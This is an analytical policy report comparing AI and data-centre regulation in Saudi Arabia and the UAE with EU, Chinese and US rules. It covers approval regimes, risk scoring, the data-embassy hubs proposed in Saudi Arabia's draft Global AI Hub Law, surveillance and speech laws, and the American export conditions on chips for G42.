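The draft's watermarking rule is broader than its European and Chinese counterparts. According to Digital Policy Alert, developers would have to embed tamper-resistant watermarks in all AI outputs and add techniques for tracking content. The EU rule covers synthetic text, images, audio and video, and applies only as far as is technically feasible. Read literally, the Saudi rule would also cover a credit score or a one-word answer, which is too short to hold a statistical watermark. SDAIA will probably have to narrow the rule.

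The draft also details companies' internal organisation. Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority opened consultation* (2026) lists an AI office that reports to SDAIA, an evaluator who reviews systems periodically, and one or more "protection representatives" who monitor systems and apply safeguards. The EU Act requires competent human oversight but doesn't prescribe this set of posts. A bank could add these posts to its compliance department, but a start-up with five employees would struggle to fill them. Starting with large companies eases this problem for a time.

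Government bodies would also have to notify SDAIA immediately after a serious incident and shut the system down as far as necessary to limit the harm, according to Digital Policy Alert. The EU Act allows more time, generally requiring providers to report serious incidents within 15 days, and sooner for the most serious ones.

### Approval before release

The Saudi draft would give a state authority the decision on whether to approve an AI system, which is closer to China's approach than to the EU's. In China, a public chatbot needs a state authority's approval before launch. The EU AI Act lets most providers of high-risk systems certify themselves. The provider checks its system against the requirements, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, and a regulator may never look at the file. Outside assessors, often private companies, are involved mainly for some biometric systems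 and for AI in products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices.

The two approvals test different things, though. China's focuses on what content a service may provide to the public. A 2024 Chinese standard for these assessments called for at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, beginning with content that incites the subversion of state power. The Saudi draft calls for evidence of safety and would apply to all high-risk systems, including those the public never sees. Access Partnership's *Saudi Arabia moves to operationalise responsible AI governance* (2026) notes that the draft also contains requirements on content moderation. SDAIA could make those part of its review, which could then still serve political ends.

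There is little evidence that SDAIA copied the approval procedure from China. Governments everywhere approve medicines before sale, and Qatar's central bank already applies the same idea to high-risk AI in finance. None of the duties that Digital Policy Alert lists matches an arbitrary detail of the Chinese system, such as the ten-working-day deadline for filing an algorithm. The four tiers can be traced fairly clearly to Europe through SDAIA's own ethics principles. SDAIA probably took the European categories and added a form of control that suited a centralised state.

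How strict the control would be depends on how SDAIA reviews the files. Approval would be little more than registration if SDAIA only checks that they are complete, but if its engineers repeat the tests, a company might wait months, and each major update could restart the process. Access Partnership describes the duty more mildly, as "audit and assurance obligations", and the approval procedure could well amount to that in practice.

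### A hiring tool in Madrid and Riyadh

Suppose a developer sells software that reads CVs and ranks job applicants for a large bank in Madrid. The EU Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses. Ranking people also involves profiling them, so the developer can't use the Act's exemption for minor tasks. From December 2027 it will have to examine its training data for bias, document the system, build in logging and human oversight, assess its own compliance and enter the tool in the EU database. It can then sell the tool without waiting for a regulator's approval. The bank must tell applicants that it uses the software and assign competent staff to oversee it. A rejected applicant can ask the bank to explain what part the tool played in the decision.

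In Riyadh, the developer would first have to find out the tool's tier. If SDAIA follows the European list, the tool will be high-risk, and the developer must submit its safety report and test results and wait. The bank, as a large company, would probably have to comply in the first phase. If the developer were small, the outcome would be less clear, because the draft could then bind the tool's buyer before its developer.

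According to Digital Policy Alert, the developer and the bank would both have to ensure that the tool works without bias or stereotyping based on "personal, social, or cultural characteristics", and check this periodically. That duty could conflict with Saudization, the policy requiring private employers to fill set shares of jobs with Saudi nationals. A tool that helps the bank meet its quota has to favour Saudi applicants, so SDAIA would need to write an exception or define bias narrowly.

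If an update made the tool reject more women, SDAIA could suspend the tool, and an EU authority could order the developer to correct or withdraw it. The rejected applicant would have less recourse in Saudi Arabia. Digital Policy Alert describes duties for companies and powers for SDAIA but no individual right to an explanation. Saudi data protection law would still require the applicant's explicit consent to a fully automated decision.

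The outcomes could differ more sharply if the developer added a feature that infers applicants' emotions from video interviews. The EU Act bans emotion recognition in the workplace, and the Commission's guidelines extend the ban to recruitment. The Saudi draft would ban the feature only if SDAIA put it in the critical tier.

### A risk framework with American sources

While the Policy was still pending, SDAIA issued its National AI Risk Management Framework. The best-supported date is 14 July 2026, given in both Arab News' *Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption* (2026) and Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority adopted National Framework* (2026). Gowling WLG says April 2026, and Elshaeri (2026), in *Saudi Arabia strengthens AI governance with unified risk framework*, reported it as new at the end of September. An undated notice from the US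 International Trade Administration, *National AI Risk Management Framework Released*, calls it a draft open for consultation. The framework is non-binding, and the Saudi news site Akhbaar24 called it a guidance reference.

The framework sets out a five-phase cycle in which an organisation describes the system and its permitted uses, identifies the risks, scores them, decides how to treat them, and monitors the results. To score a risk, the organisation rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 4 and multiplies the two numbers. A likelihood of less than 1% a year is "rare", 1–10% is "unlikely", 10–50% is "likely", and anything higher is "near-certain". A product of 1 or 2 is a low risk, 3 to 6 medium, 8 to 12 high, and 16 catastrophic.

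For the hiring tool, a 30% yearly chance of systematic discrimination would count as "likely", or 3. If the bank also rates the impact as high, or 3, the score is 9 and the risk is high. The bank must then choose to avoid, reduce, transfer or accept the risk. If better training data cut the chance to 5%, the score would fall to 6, a medium risk. The framework's own example is a language model that helps civil servants draft internal reports, with a person checking everything. Gowling WLG reports that this example yields eight risks, all medium.

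The scoring works poorly for rare disasters. A catastrophe, such as a threat to public safety, with a 0.9% yearly chance scores 1 × 4 and counts as medium, the same band as the drafting assistant's risks. Even a 40% chance scores 12, which counts as "high", and a catastrophe reaches the top band only if its chance is at least 50%. Organisations can set stricter limits, but one that relies on the chart's colours could badly underrate a dangerous system.

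The framework also doesn't show which tier of the draft Policy a system belongs to. It scores individual risks, while the Policy classifies whole systems, and the two use different names for their levels. If the hiring tool had one high risk and seven medium ones, the developer would still not know whether it needed SDAIA's approval.

Gowling WLG says that SDAIA reviewed leading international frameworks, and the draft's content suggests that it probably used the NIST framework. The Saudi text gives four reasons why AI risk is hard to measure: outside components, poor metrics, changes over a system's life, and the gap between tests and real use. All four appear in the same order in a longer list in the NIST framework. Both documents also distinguish between harm to people, to organisations and to a wider system that includes supply chains and natural resources.

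The seven categories of risk appear to come from a different American source, the AI Risk Repository, which Peter Slattery of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues published in 2024. The Saudi categories are bias and discrimination, privacy, misinformation, harmful use, human–machine interaction, socioeconomic effects, and safety and limitations. The repository has seven nearly identical domains in the same order. It also classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI caused it, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment, and the Saudi framework uses the same three criteria. Although the framework does not cite the repository, these similarities are strong evidence of borrowing.

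SDAIA presents the policy's ethical foundation as its own and bases it on Islamic values such as justice, human dignity and doing no harm. The practical provisions come largely from American documents. Saudi Arabia could draw on these without a chip deal or pressure from Washington because they are free, public and voluntary. A company that already follows NIST's framework will find much of the Saudi one familiar, which helps the Saudi government because it wants American firms to invest.

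### The push to adopt AI

SDAIA is also trying to increase the government's use of AI. The Council of Ministers named 2026 the "Year of Artificial Intelligence", and in late June SDAIA published a draft AI-First Policy, with comments due by 28 July. According to DGA Group, the policy would make AI the default consideration when public bodies design services and run operations. Akhbaar24 listed the policy's aims as higher productivity, better services and lower costs. The draft also calls for human oversight and data protection.

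The name may come from the EU, since the Commission's Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 also promoted an "AI first policy", under which organisations consider AI as a possible solution when they make strategic decisions. But the phrase was already a business slogan, so the match is weak evidence. The Saudi version builds on SDAIA's AI Adoption Framework, a guide for public and private organisations, or at least shares its outlook. Al Tamimi & Company's *KSA's New AI Adoption Framework* explains that the framework treats an 8% gain in operational efficiency as a key sign of success.

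The two drafts could give a ministry conflicting incentives. A ministry that wants software to detect benefit fraud would have a reason to buy it quickly under the AI-First Policy, but might then have to wait for SDAIA's approval under the Responsible AI Policy. The policies do not formally contradict each other, because a ministry can consider AI and decide against it. However, SDAIA would be judging systems whose adoption it had encouraged, some of which its own National Center for AI may have built. Giving high-risk approvals to an independent body would remove this conflict of interest, but the draft Responsible AI Policy gives them to SDAIA.

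Most published business reactions come from advisers. Access Partnership told companies that an AI law had not "arrived overnight" but that they should expect closer attention to how they design, document and monitor their systems. DGA Group warned government bodies against creating more bureaucracy for companies and users, and advised companies to treat the non-binding texts as a guide to later rules and procurement requirements. Both firms advise clients on such matters, so they have some interest in making the drafts sound important, but their view of where policy is heading seems right.

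In its notice on the risk framework, the US International Trade Administration urged American companies to comment through Istitlaa, calling this an opportunity to shape Saudi AI governance. American suppliers would have the strongest reason to object to pre-release approval if SDAIA classified general-purpose models as high-risk, because new models might then reach Saudi users late or not at all. That would also deprive ministries of tools they are supposed to consider under the AI-First Policy, so SDAIA will probably keep such models out of the high-risk tier or approve them quickly.

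## Saudi Arabia's draft law on foreign data centres

The Responsible AI Policy would put AI systems in the kingdom under Saudi rules. A draft from a year earlier, the Global AI Hub Law, would instead let foreign law apply inside certain data centres in Saudi Arabia. The kingdom would not have to choose between European and American rules for these centres, because each could operate under the law of a different foreign country.

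Finance minister Mohammed Al-Jadaan announced the plan in Davos in January 2025, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST), which regulates telecoms and cloud services, consulted on a draft from 14 April to 14 May. CST (2025) said the law should attract investment in data centres and AI and give governments a place abroad to keep their services running.

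### Estonia's servers in Luxembourg

The draft builds on the idea of a data embassy, a data centre in one country that operates under the law of another. Estonia and Luxembourg agreed on the first one in 2017. Estonia keeps its land register and many other public records only in digital form, and it wanted copies that would survive an invasion or a cyberattack. Luxembourg promised that its officials would not search or seize the data, or enter the server rooms without Estonia's permission.

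The two governments wrote a treaty for this because the 1961 Vienna Convention, which protects embassies and diplomats, may not cover data centres. EnterpriseAM raised the same doubt about the Saudi plan. Saudi Arabia's draft would create a general scheme for such agreements, though not the first in the Gulf. Computer Weekly's *Data embassies and US embargo halt give Saudi AI hope* notes that Bahrain has had a data embassy law since 2018 and that the UAE has made agreements with France and Italy. Bahrain's law applies the law of a foreign customer's home country to data the customer stores in Bahrain. One of the three Saudi models works the same way, so the drafters may have borrowed it from Bahrain.

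### Three kinds of hub

A "hub" is a data centre or a physically separate part of one, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). The table combines that account with the article-by-article summary in Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025) and the extracts in Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*.

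| | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | A foreign government ("guest country"), for its own data | A private operator, for itself or its subscribers | Customers of a provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia |
| Who signs | The guest country and Saudi Arabia | The guest country and the operator, each with the Saudi side | The provider, with Saudi approval; no treaty necessarily required |
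| Law governing the data | The guest country's | The guest country's | That of the customer's home country, if Saudi Arabia has approved it |
| Saudi courts and authorities | Normally kept out by immunities | Role inside the hub unclear | Must help enforce the home country's final orders |
| After termination | Privileges last for the period in the treaty | Same | Protection lasts 120 days, or longer if the notice allows |

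The private hub is the closest to Estonia's arrangement. The guest country would run it, and Saudi Arabia would provide protection and resources. According to *KSA*, a note for the law firm Bird & Bird (O'Connell, 2025), Saudi officials could enter only in an emergency such as a fire.

An extended hub would give a company some of the same protection, but its government would have to guarantee that the company complies with the law. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) found it unclear whether the operator would get the immunities of a private hub. Outside the hub, the operator would remain under Saudi law, so a Saudi court could still hear a pay dispute at its Riyadh sales office.

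In a virtual hub, foreign law would cover only "customer content", meaning the software, data, text, images and other material that customers or their users store or process there. Courts in the customer's home country could order the provider to produce, disclose or preserve this content. But Saudi Arabia would keep the right to "take action" if it "reasonably considers" that hosting the content could be a harmful act against the kingdom or any other state, or could interfere in another state's internal affairs.

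The Council of Ministers or its delegate could terminate any of these arrangements to protect the kingdom's safety, national security and sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations with the foreign state ended. Saudi Arabia cut relations with Qatar in June 2017 and restored them only in January 2021. If the law had been in force then, a Qatari bank with its records in a virtual hub might have had four months to move them.

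### When the guest is an AI company

Estonia's servers in Luxembourg hold backups. If Luxembourg had ended the agreement, Estonia would have lost a safeguard, but its ministries would have kept working from the originals in Tallinn. Both countries apply EU data protection law and answer to the EU's Court of Justice. An AI company in a Saudi hub, by contrast, would do its main work there, and no shared court would have authority over both sides.

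The 120-day period is long enough to retrieve most data. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which can be transferred in about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. A training archive of 100 petabytes would take about 93 days even at 100 gigabits per second, so a company with that much data would have to start almost immediately.

Replacing the computing power is much harder. In its investor brochure, *KSA's National Service Catalogue for AI Data Centers* (2026), the Saudi communications ministry (MCIT) offers a new data centre with a full grid connection in under 30 months and calls this among the fastest times in the world. A company that had to leave in four months would probably have nowhere to put its chips, and might need American permission to move them to a third country. If the chips were serving a chatbot, its users would notice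 the loss immediately.

A company that wants to train its own model would need an extended hub, the only type in which a private operator can host its own work under foreign law. An extended hub requires a treaty, so the company would depend on its government's willingness to vouch for it. A virtual hub avoids this dependence but protects only customer content. If a French hospital used a chatbot hosted in a virtual hub, its patients' records and its staff's questions would count as customer content. The provider's model weights probably would not, which would leave them under Saudi law.

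### Three requests for one address

Suppose a Portuguese ministry uses a virtual hub to store a register of residents that includes the home address of a Saudi dissident in Lisbon, and the hub's provider is the Saudi subsidiary of an American cloud company. One such company, Amazon Web Services, said in August that its first Saudi cloud region would launch in December 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026).

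If a US prosecutor wants the address for a criminal investigation, an American warrant has no force in Riyadh, because the hub law gives only Portugal's courts and authorities jurisdiction over the register. But the prosecutor can serve the warrant on the parent company in the United States. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data they control, even when the servers are abroad. Article 48 of the GDPR recognises such an order only if it rests on an international agreement, so the company could face conflicting duties, which the Saudi law would not resolve. The ministry could protect stored records by encrypting them and keeping the key. Encryption offers less protection if an AI model has to read the records, because ordinary processing requires decrypted data.

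A Saudi court wants the same address for a case against the dissident. The court should refuse to order disclosure, because Portugal has exclusive jurisdiction over the content. The Saudi authorities could still argue that the register helps shelter someone who is harming the kingdom, and invoke their right to "take action". That phrase is broad, and the authorities themselves would decide whether the facts fit it. Portugal could protest diplomatically, but without a treaty it would have no agreed procedure for contesting the decision.

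Portugal's data protection authority wants to know who has looked up the address. It can order the ministry to answer, wherever the servers are. If it needs evidence from the provider, the Saudi authorities should help enforce a final order for customer content. However, the provider's access logs may not count as customer content.

The regulator might also object to the hub itself. Under the GDPR, giving personal data to a provider in Saudi Arabia is a transfer abroad, whatever law Saudi Arabia then applies to it. The European Commission has not recognised Saudi protection as adequate, so the ministry would need contractual safeguards and have to check whether Saudi law undermines them. The right to "take action" would count against the hub. Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, hoped that hubs would let the GDPR and the EU AI Act apply "without any complex implementation procedure", but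 that seems optimistic for virtual hubs.

A private hub would give the ministry a much stronger position. If the ministry's own staff ran the servers, the American prosecutor would have no cloud company to serve with a legal demand and would have to ask Portugal for help. Treaty immunities would constrain the Saudi court. Moving the data to the hub would probably not count as a "transfer" under the GDPR, since the ministry would not be giving it to another organisation. But the ministry would have to negotiate the treaty and staff a data centre thousands of kilometres away.

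### A hosting law with "AI" in its title

The word "AI" appears only in the draft's title, as CMS pointed out, and it may be there simply for marketing. The text refers to "advanced technologies" and sets no duties for testing, documenting or labelling a model. One reason is probably that separate Saudi agencies handle the two subjects, with CST regulating data centres and SDAIA writing AI policy. The draft is also meant to bring in foreign computing, and new Saudi duties for models would work against that.

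The AI rules inside a hub would therefore depend on the guest country. A hub under US law would have very few AI rules. A hub under French law would be subject to the EU AI Act, but most of the Act's duties for providers would not apply to a chatbot that a French company offered only to users in Saudi Arabia. It is unclear whether the Saudi risk tiers would apply in the hub. If they did not, such a chatbot could be less regulated than one in Paris or in an ordinary Riyadh data centre.

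### Advertised, but apparently not enacted

The law was probably still a draft in late 2026. CMS's guide to Saudi AI regulation describes it as not yet in force. The data-centre company Introl, in *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies as First G20 Nation with AI Hub*, expected the final text in early 2026. The law will take effect 60 days after the government publishes it in the Official Gazette.

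The communications ministry (MCIT), however, tells investors in its August 2026 catalogue that regulations are "available" under the "new Global AI Hub Law". The catalogue gives no decree number, publication date or guest country, so the ministry may have been advertising a law it expected to be approved, or the Council of Ministers may have approved a text without publishing it. No state appears to have signed an agreement for a private or extended hub.

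The catalogue also describes extended hubs as giving governments and private operators "full sovereignty and diplomatic immunity", although CMS had found the 2025 draft unclear on this point. Either the text has changed or the ministry is overselling it. The catalogue's page on the law does not mention the government's power to terminate a hub.

### Investors' hopes and doubts

Saudi Arabia has land and power, but it needs foreign customers. MCIT puts the country's data-centre capacity at about 470 megawatts in 2026 and aims for 3 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2030, more than six times as much. Saudi demand alone may not use all that capacity. A hub could reassure a foreign bank that its records would stay under its own country's law, and spare a cloud company from adapting its service to another legal system. Jade Masri, an investment adviser in Dubai, told Computer Weekly that the arrangement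 would reduce multinationals' compliance costs and investors' cost of capital.

The draft may also have been aimed at Washington. When CST published it, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule was about to limit Saudi access to advanced chips. EnterpriseAM, citing Bloomberg, reported that hubs could give the United States control over computing power in the kingdom and keep it from China. An American hub, with US law applying where the chips are, would then be a condition of Saudi access to them. The rule was withdrawn in the same week that the consultation closed, which made this use of the law less urgent and may help explain the delay.

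The main doubt is whether a guest can rely on the promised legal protection. Stephen Beard, who arranges data-centre deals for the property firm Knight Frank, called the law "optically a fantastic move" but asked, "Who decides the law in Saudi Arabia?" He said developers want a higher return there because of such risks. The catalogue offers power prices fixed for 15 years, but the Council of Ministers could end the legal protection at any time on national security grounds. The law firms' summaries mention no appeal, independent review or compensation. A treaty could add arbitration for users of private and extended hubs, but a virtual hub's customers may have no treaty to rely on.

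Other governments have similar concerns. At a Davos session in January 2026 on a global framework for such arrangements, Malaysia's digital minister said shortages of water and energy limit data centres, according to Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* (2026). The World Economic Forum and the consultancy Bain published the framework that May. Its baseline terms for negotiation include logged disclosures of access, portability on exit and confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Digital Embassies Get a Global Rulebook in WEF and Bain White Paper*. They would address several of the Portuguese ministry's problems, but the framework is not binding. Saudi Arabia could make its offer more credible by writing these terms into the law and narrowing the right to "take action".

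Better legal terms would not protect data centres from attack. After the US and Israeli strikes on Iran, retaliatory drone and missile attacks damaged several Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain (Arab News, *Emerging risks in the digital infrastructure push*, 2026). Estonia chose Luxembourg to hold its backup records because it wanted them somewhere safer than home. A European government would struggle to justify a backup site in the Gulf on those grounds, though a company that mainly needs cheap power might accept the risk.

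## The UAE's decision to govern AI without an AI act

Saudi Arabia has drafted rules that would ban some AI systems and require approval for others. The United Arab Emirates has no such law, and CMS's *AI laws and regulation in United Arab Emirates* lists none as forthcoming. The government issued a decree-law on AI in December 2026, but it covers the federal government's own use of AI, including by contractors doing government work. It places no general duties on companies that develop or sell AI to the public.

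### A strategy and a charter

The UAE appointed Omar Al Olama as its first minister of state for AI in October 2017. It launched a national AI strategy the same month, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The strategy aims to make the country a world leader by 2031 and to bring AI into health care, education, transport, energy and public services. Morgan Lewis puts its economic target at 335 billion dirhams (about $91 billion) of extra growth. The strategy guides ministries and places no duties on companies. Many governments were writing such plans at the time, so its similarity to China's, which was published three months earlier with a 2030 deadline, is weak evidence of Chinese influence.

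*The UAE Charter for the Development & Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which the UAE government issued in July 2024, has twelve principles, each a sentence or a short paragraph long. It calls privacy "a top priority" and encourages "modifying or removing systems that pose risks". It names no regulator, complaint procedure or penalty, so a company that kept a dangerous system on the market would face no sanction under it. The twelfth principle is to comply with treaties and local laws, which already bind companies.

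CMS finds the OECD's and UNESCO's principles in the UAE's approach. The charter's principle on public awareness of AI is slight evidence of UNESCO's influence, since UNESCO's Recommendation has a similar one. In October 2024 the Cabinet also approved an official position on international AI policy, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Cabinet approves UAE’s stance on AI Policy to reinfore its global leadership* (2024). This position guides the country's diplomacy.

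### The institutions

Abu Dhabi, the largest and richest emirate, set up an Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council in January 2024. The council directs the emirate's policy on AI research, infrastructure and investment, but it is not a licensing body. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser. He also chairs G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, and MGX, a state-owned investor in AI.

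In April 2025 the federal government announced a Regulatory Intelligence Office to help write laws with AI. The Decoder's *UAE bets big on AI to literally rewrite the rules* quotes Dubai's ruler, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, as promising a "faster and more precise" process. In November 2026 the Cabinet's secretary-general, Maryam Al Hammadi, said the AI system should speed up law-making by as much as 70%, Al Bayan reported. It would monitor changes around the world, find gaps in UAE law and propose drafts for specialists to review. The government hopes to make it available to public bodies and lawyers in 2027.

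The office changes how the state writes its laws and imposes no obligations on AI developers. It could still affect how the UAE borrows rules from other countries, since a draft might combine clauses from several of them without anyone recording where they came from. Marie Chowdhry, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime*, expects businesses to face more frequent rule changes if the plan succeeds.

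The Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data, created in June 2026, is more likely to produce rules for companies. It combines the AI minister's office, the telecoms regulator's digital-government arm and the dormant data office. *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda* (Ata, 2026) lists among its tasks developing legislation and coordinating the government's adoption of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Al Olama heads the authority, so the body that would regulate AI also has to promote it, as with SDAIA in Saudi Arabia.

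The table sets out the main instruments.

| | Who must do what | Who enforces it | Closest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI strategy, 2017 | Ministries pursue goals for 2031 | AI minister coordinates | National AI plans of the time |
| Charter, 2024 | No legal duties | Nobody | OECD and UNESCO principles |
| Decree-law on federal bodies, 2026 | Federal bodies and contractors assess risks, review outputs and inform people affected | Cabinet sets the controls | US rules for federal agencies |
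| Election policy | Candidates disclose their use of AI | National Elections Committee | No clear model |
| Dubai's self-driving law, 2023 | Operators get a licence | Dubai's transport authority | No clear model |
| DIFC Regulation 10, 2023 | Firms in the zone give notice and limit autonomous processing of personal data | Zone's data protection commissioner | OECD, British and EU texts |
| Media law, 2023 | Publishers follow content standards | National Media Authority and local regulators | UAE press law of 1980 |
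| Cybercrime law, 2021 | Everyone avoids the listed offences | Prosecutors and courts | UAE cybercrime law of 2012 |

### Binding rules for narrow uses

The government wants a 50% shift to AI agents in its work within two years, according to Al Hammadi. The December decree-law gives federal bodies a legal basis for this. They can use AI in their decisions without an amendment to every statute that gives a power to an official, Al Bayan reported. The AI may analyse a case and recommend an outcome, but it may not replace the responsible body where the law leaves room for judgement. The amount of human review depends on the risk and on how independently the system works. People keep their existing rights to object or appeal.

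Al Hammadi gave the example of an AI agent that processes and issues a trade licence. She said the applicant should know who is responsible and be able to contest a wrong or biased decision. But the decree-law applies to federal bodies, and trade licences are usually issued by an emirate's economic department, so the law would probably not protect this applicant.

The decree-law resembles the White House budget office's instructions of April 2025, which require US agencies to assess "high-impact" AI, keep it under human oversight and offer a way to appeal. The resemblance is too general to show that the UAE borrowed from them. The decree-law could eventually go further than the US instructions, because one clause lets the Cabinet regulate the use of AI in professions that federal bodies supervise, which might bring some private practitioners under binding rules.

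Other rules apply to particular activities. The federal Regulations Lab lets companies test a technology when existing law blocks it or no law covers it. Driverless vehicles went through the lab and now operate commercially, while the Cabinet's decision on how to regulate them is still in preparation. For elections to the Federal National Council, an advisory assembly, a policy requires disclosure, review and monitoring of AI in campaigns, according to Scene Now's *UAE Becomes First Country to Regulate AI in Election Campaigns*. (The title is doubtful, since South Korea restricted campaign deepfakes in January 2024.)

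Courts can also apply general law to AI. Thomson Reuters' *Key Legal Updates in the UAE* (2026) lists a "wasted costs" order in the Abu Dhabi Global Market over unverified AI-generated legal research. Such orders make lawyers pay costs that their misconduct caused. They come from English law, which the zone applies directly.

### The case for soft law

Officials mostly argue that rules must keep pace with technology. Al Olama has compared overregulating AI to the Ottoman Empire's resistance to the printing press, which he blames for the region's decline. Historians dispute that the sultans ever imposed a general ban. Al Hammadi, quoted in the UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026), wants an agile system in which "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human".

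The UAE can make binding law quickly because the president can issue a decree-law with the Cabinet's approval, without waiting for a vote in an elected parliament. The delays come after the law is issued, and faster drafting will not help if ministries do not finish the regulations needed to implement it. The 2021 data protection law still had no executive regulations five years later.

The appeal to investors is stronger, because a start-up can launch a product without paying for a conformity assessment. But investors want to know who will be liable if the product fails. In October 2026 a columnist in Al Bayan called for legislation that divides responsibility among developers, operators and users. The Federal National Council has recommended a review of laws on AI and data protection, according to Dubai Eye's *UAE FNC adopts recommendations on AI*. The Dubai International Financial Centre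 has attracted foreign banks with more detailed rules than the mainland's, which suggests that many firms value predictability at least as much as light regulation.

An opinion piece in Arabian Business attacks European compliance costs, calling the EU AI Act's classification system "byzantine" and saying the Act practically guarantees Europe's technological irrelevance. That is exaggerated, since the Act imposes no new duties on most AI systems. An Emirati company that sells a high-risk system in Europe will have to comply anyway, so soft law at home saves money mainly on products for the UAE or other lightly regulated countries. Still, the EU has postponed its high-risk duties until December 2027, and the UAE has probably lost little by waiting to see how they work.

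### A face on a police camera

Toukan (2025) warns in *The Gulf's AI Rise and the Risk of Entrenching Authoritarianism* that non-binding rules could lead to "ethicswashing", in which ethical language replaces real limits. She points to the Gulf states' record of surveillance and of repressing critics abroad, and argues that AI without adequate safeguards could help them quash dissent.

UAE law supports the concern about surveillance. If a police camera in Dubai recognised a woman near an unauthorised demonstration, the charter's statements on privacy would give her no enforceable rights. The federal data protection law excludes public entities. The December decree-law covers federal bodies, but Dubai's police force belongs to the emirate. Even a federal force might be exempt, because the decree-law excludes tools that only analyse information, and a system that flags a face for an officer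 could count as one.

The UAE's cybercrime law punishes surveillance by private individuals. Article 44 of *Federal Decree-Law No. (34) of 2021 On Countering Rumors and Cybercrimes* sets a penalty of at least six months in prison, a fine of at least 150,000 dirhams (about $41,000), or both for eavesdropping on people or tracking their location to invade their privacy. However, the article exempts cases "authorized by law", so it offers little protection against the police.

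Copying the EU AI Act would not necessarily help her either. The Act bans real-time facial recognition by police, but with exceptions that generally need approval from a court or an independent authority, and it does not cover national security. A government that treats protest as a security matter could adopt the whole text and keep using facial recognition on protesters. The main problem is therefore the exemptions for the state, and making the charter binding would achieve little unless it also bound the police.

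### A picture of a minister

The UAE already has many binding laws on speech. Under Article 25 of the cybercrime law, publishing material intended to mock the state, its institutions or its national public figures carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to 500,000 dirhams (about $136,000). This could apply to someone who uses an image generator to mock a minister and posts the picture online. If the person altered a real photograph to insult the minister, Article 44 sets a minimum of one year in prison, a fine of at least 250,000 dirhams, or both.

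He may also have broken the media rules. *Using AI to create images of public figures?* (Ata, 2026) reports that the National Media Authority warned in September 2026 that AI-generated images of national symbols or public figures need prior official approval. *Cabinet Resolution No. (42) of 2025 Regarding the Administrative Violations and Penalties* (UAE Cabinet, 2025) sets fines of up to 500,000 dirhams for disrespecting the system of governance or its symbols, and up to 100,000 dirhams for a first offence of publishing false news. He could challenge a fine within 15 days, but only by appealing to the body that imposed it, and the challenge would fail if that body did not answer within another 15 days.

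In the UAE, publishing false information that contradicts official sources carries at least a year in prison, and at least two during a crisis or disaster, according to Gulf Today's *Up to Dhs200,000 fine and jail for spreading rumours and false news* (2022). A resident who reposted a chatbot's mistaken account of a flood could therefore face a heavier penalty than any in the country's AI policy.

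The developer's position is less clear. *Federal Decree by Law No. (55) of 2023 Concerning Media Regulation* covers "any modern or future technology that may be integrated into the media sector" but excludes private correspondence. A chatbot's answer to one person may count as private correspondence, but AI-written articles on a news site would not. The law also applies in free zones, unlike the new decree-law on AI.

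These laws also protect ordinary people. If a stranger turns someone's photograph into a degrading deepfake, the victim can ask for a prosecution under Article 44. But the same laws punish satire and dissent, and the charter does not limit them, since it requires compliance with local law. Users risk prison for what they publish with an AI model, even though a developer in the UAE faces few legal consequences for releasing one that is poorly tested.

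### How American is it?

For developers, the UAE's rules resemble those of the United States. Neither country's federal law requires companies to test, document or register general-purpose models before release. Toukan suggests that Washington's laissez-faire approach may encourage the Gulf states to follow suit. That approach probably reinforces the UAE's choice, but did not cause it. The UAE was already relying on soft law when its charter came out in July 2024. At that time, President Biden's 2023 executive order still required American developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, a requirement the Trump administration later dropped.

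The UAE differs from the US, however, on speech and ownership. The US constitution would protect the man who posted the picture of the minister. The UAE's content rules are closer in purpose to China's, but China screens public chatbots before launch, while the UAE mostly punishes people after publication. There is also little reason to think it copied China's rules, since the UAE's press law dates from 1980 and its cybercrime law was in force before China regulated generative AI.

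Abu Dhabi also owns much of the industry an AI act would regulate. The Technology Innovation Institute, which built the Falcon models, belongs to the emirate's government, and Arabian Business reports that MGX is aiming for $100 billion in assets. An owner can tell a company to delay a model or drop a customer without publishing a rule, so the government may see less need for a statute. Outsiders cannot easily check such instructions, which helps explain why the United States wanted written commitments from G42.

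## G42 and the American conditions on chips

G42 runs data centres and cloud services and builds AI systems for hospitals and government offices. It employed about 25,000 people in 2025, according to Middle East AI News' *New US-UAE agreement sure to accelerate G42's US plans*. American export rules and contracts affect it far more than Emirati law does. They influence which chips it can buy, who may work in its data centres and, perhaps soon, who owns it.

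### The break with China

The UAE came under the American chip rules in October 2023, when BIS extended its chip licence requirement to more groups of countries. One of these was group D:4, which included the UAE and is for countries that raise concerns about missile technology. A chip needs a licence if its "total processing performance" is 4,800 or more, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), and some less powerful chips need one too. This figure is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of the time, scores about 15,800, so shipping it to G42 required a licence.

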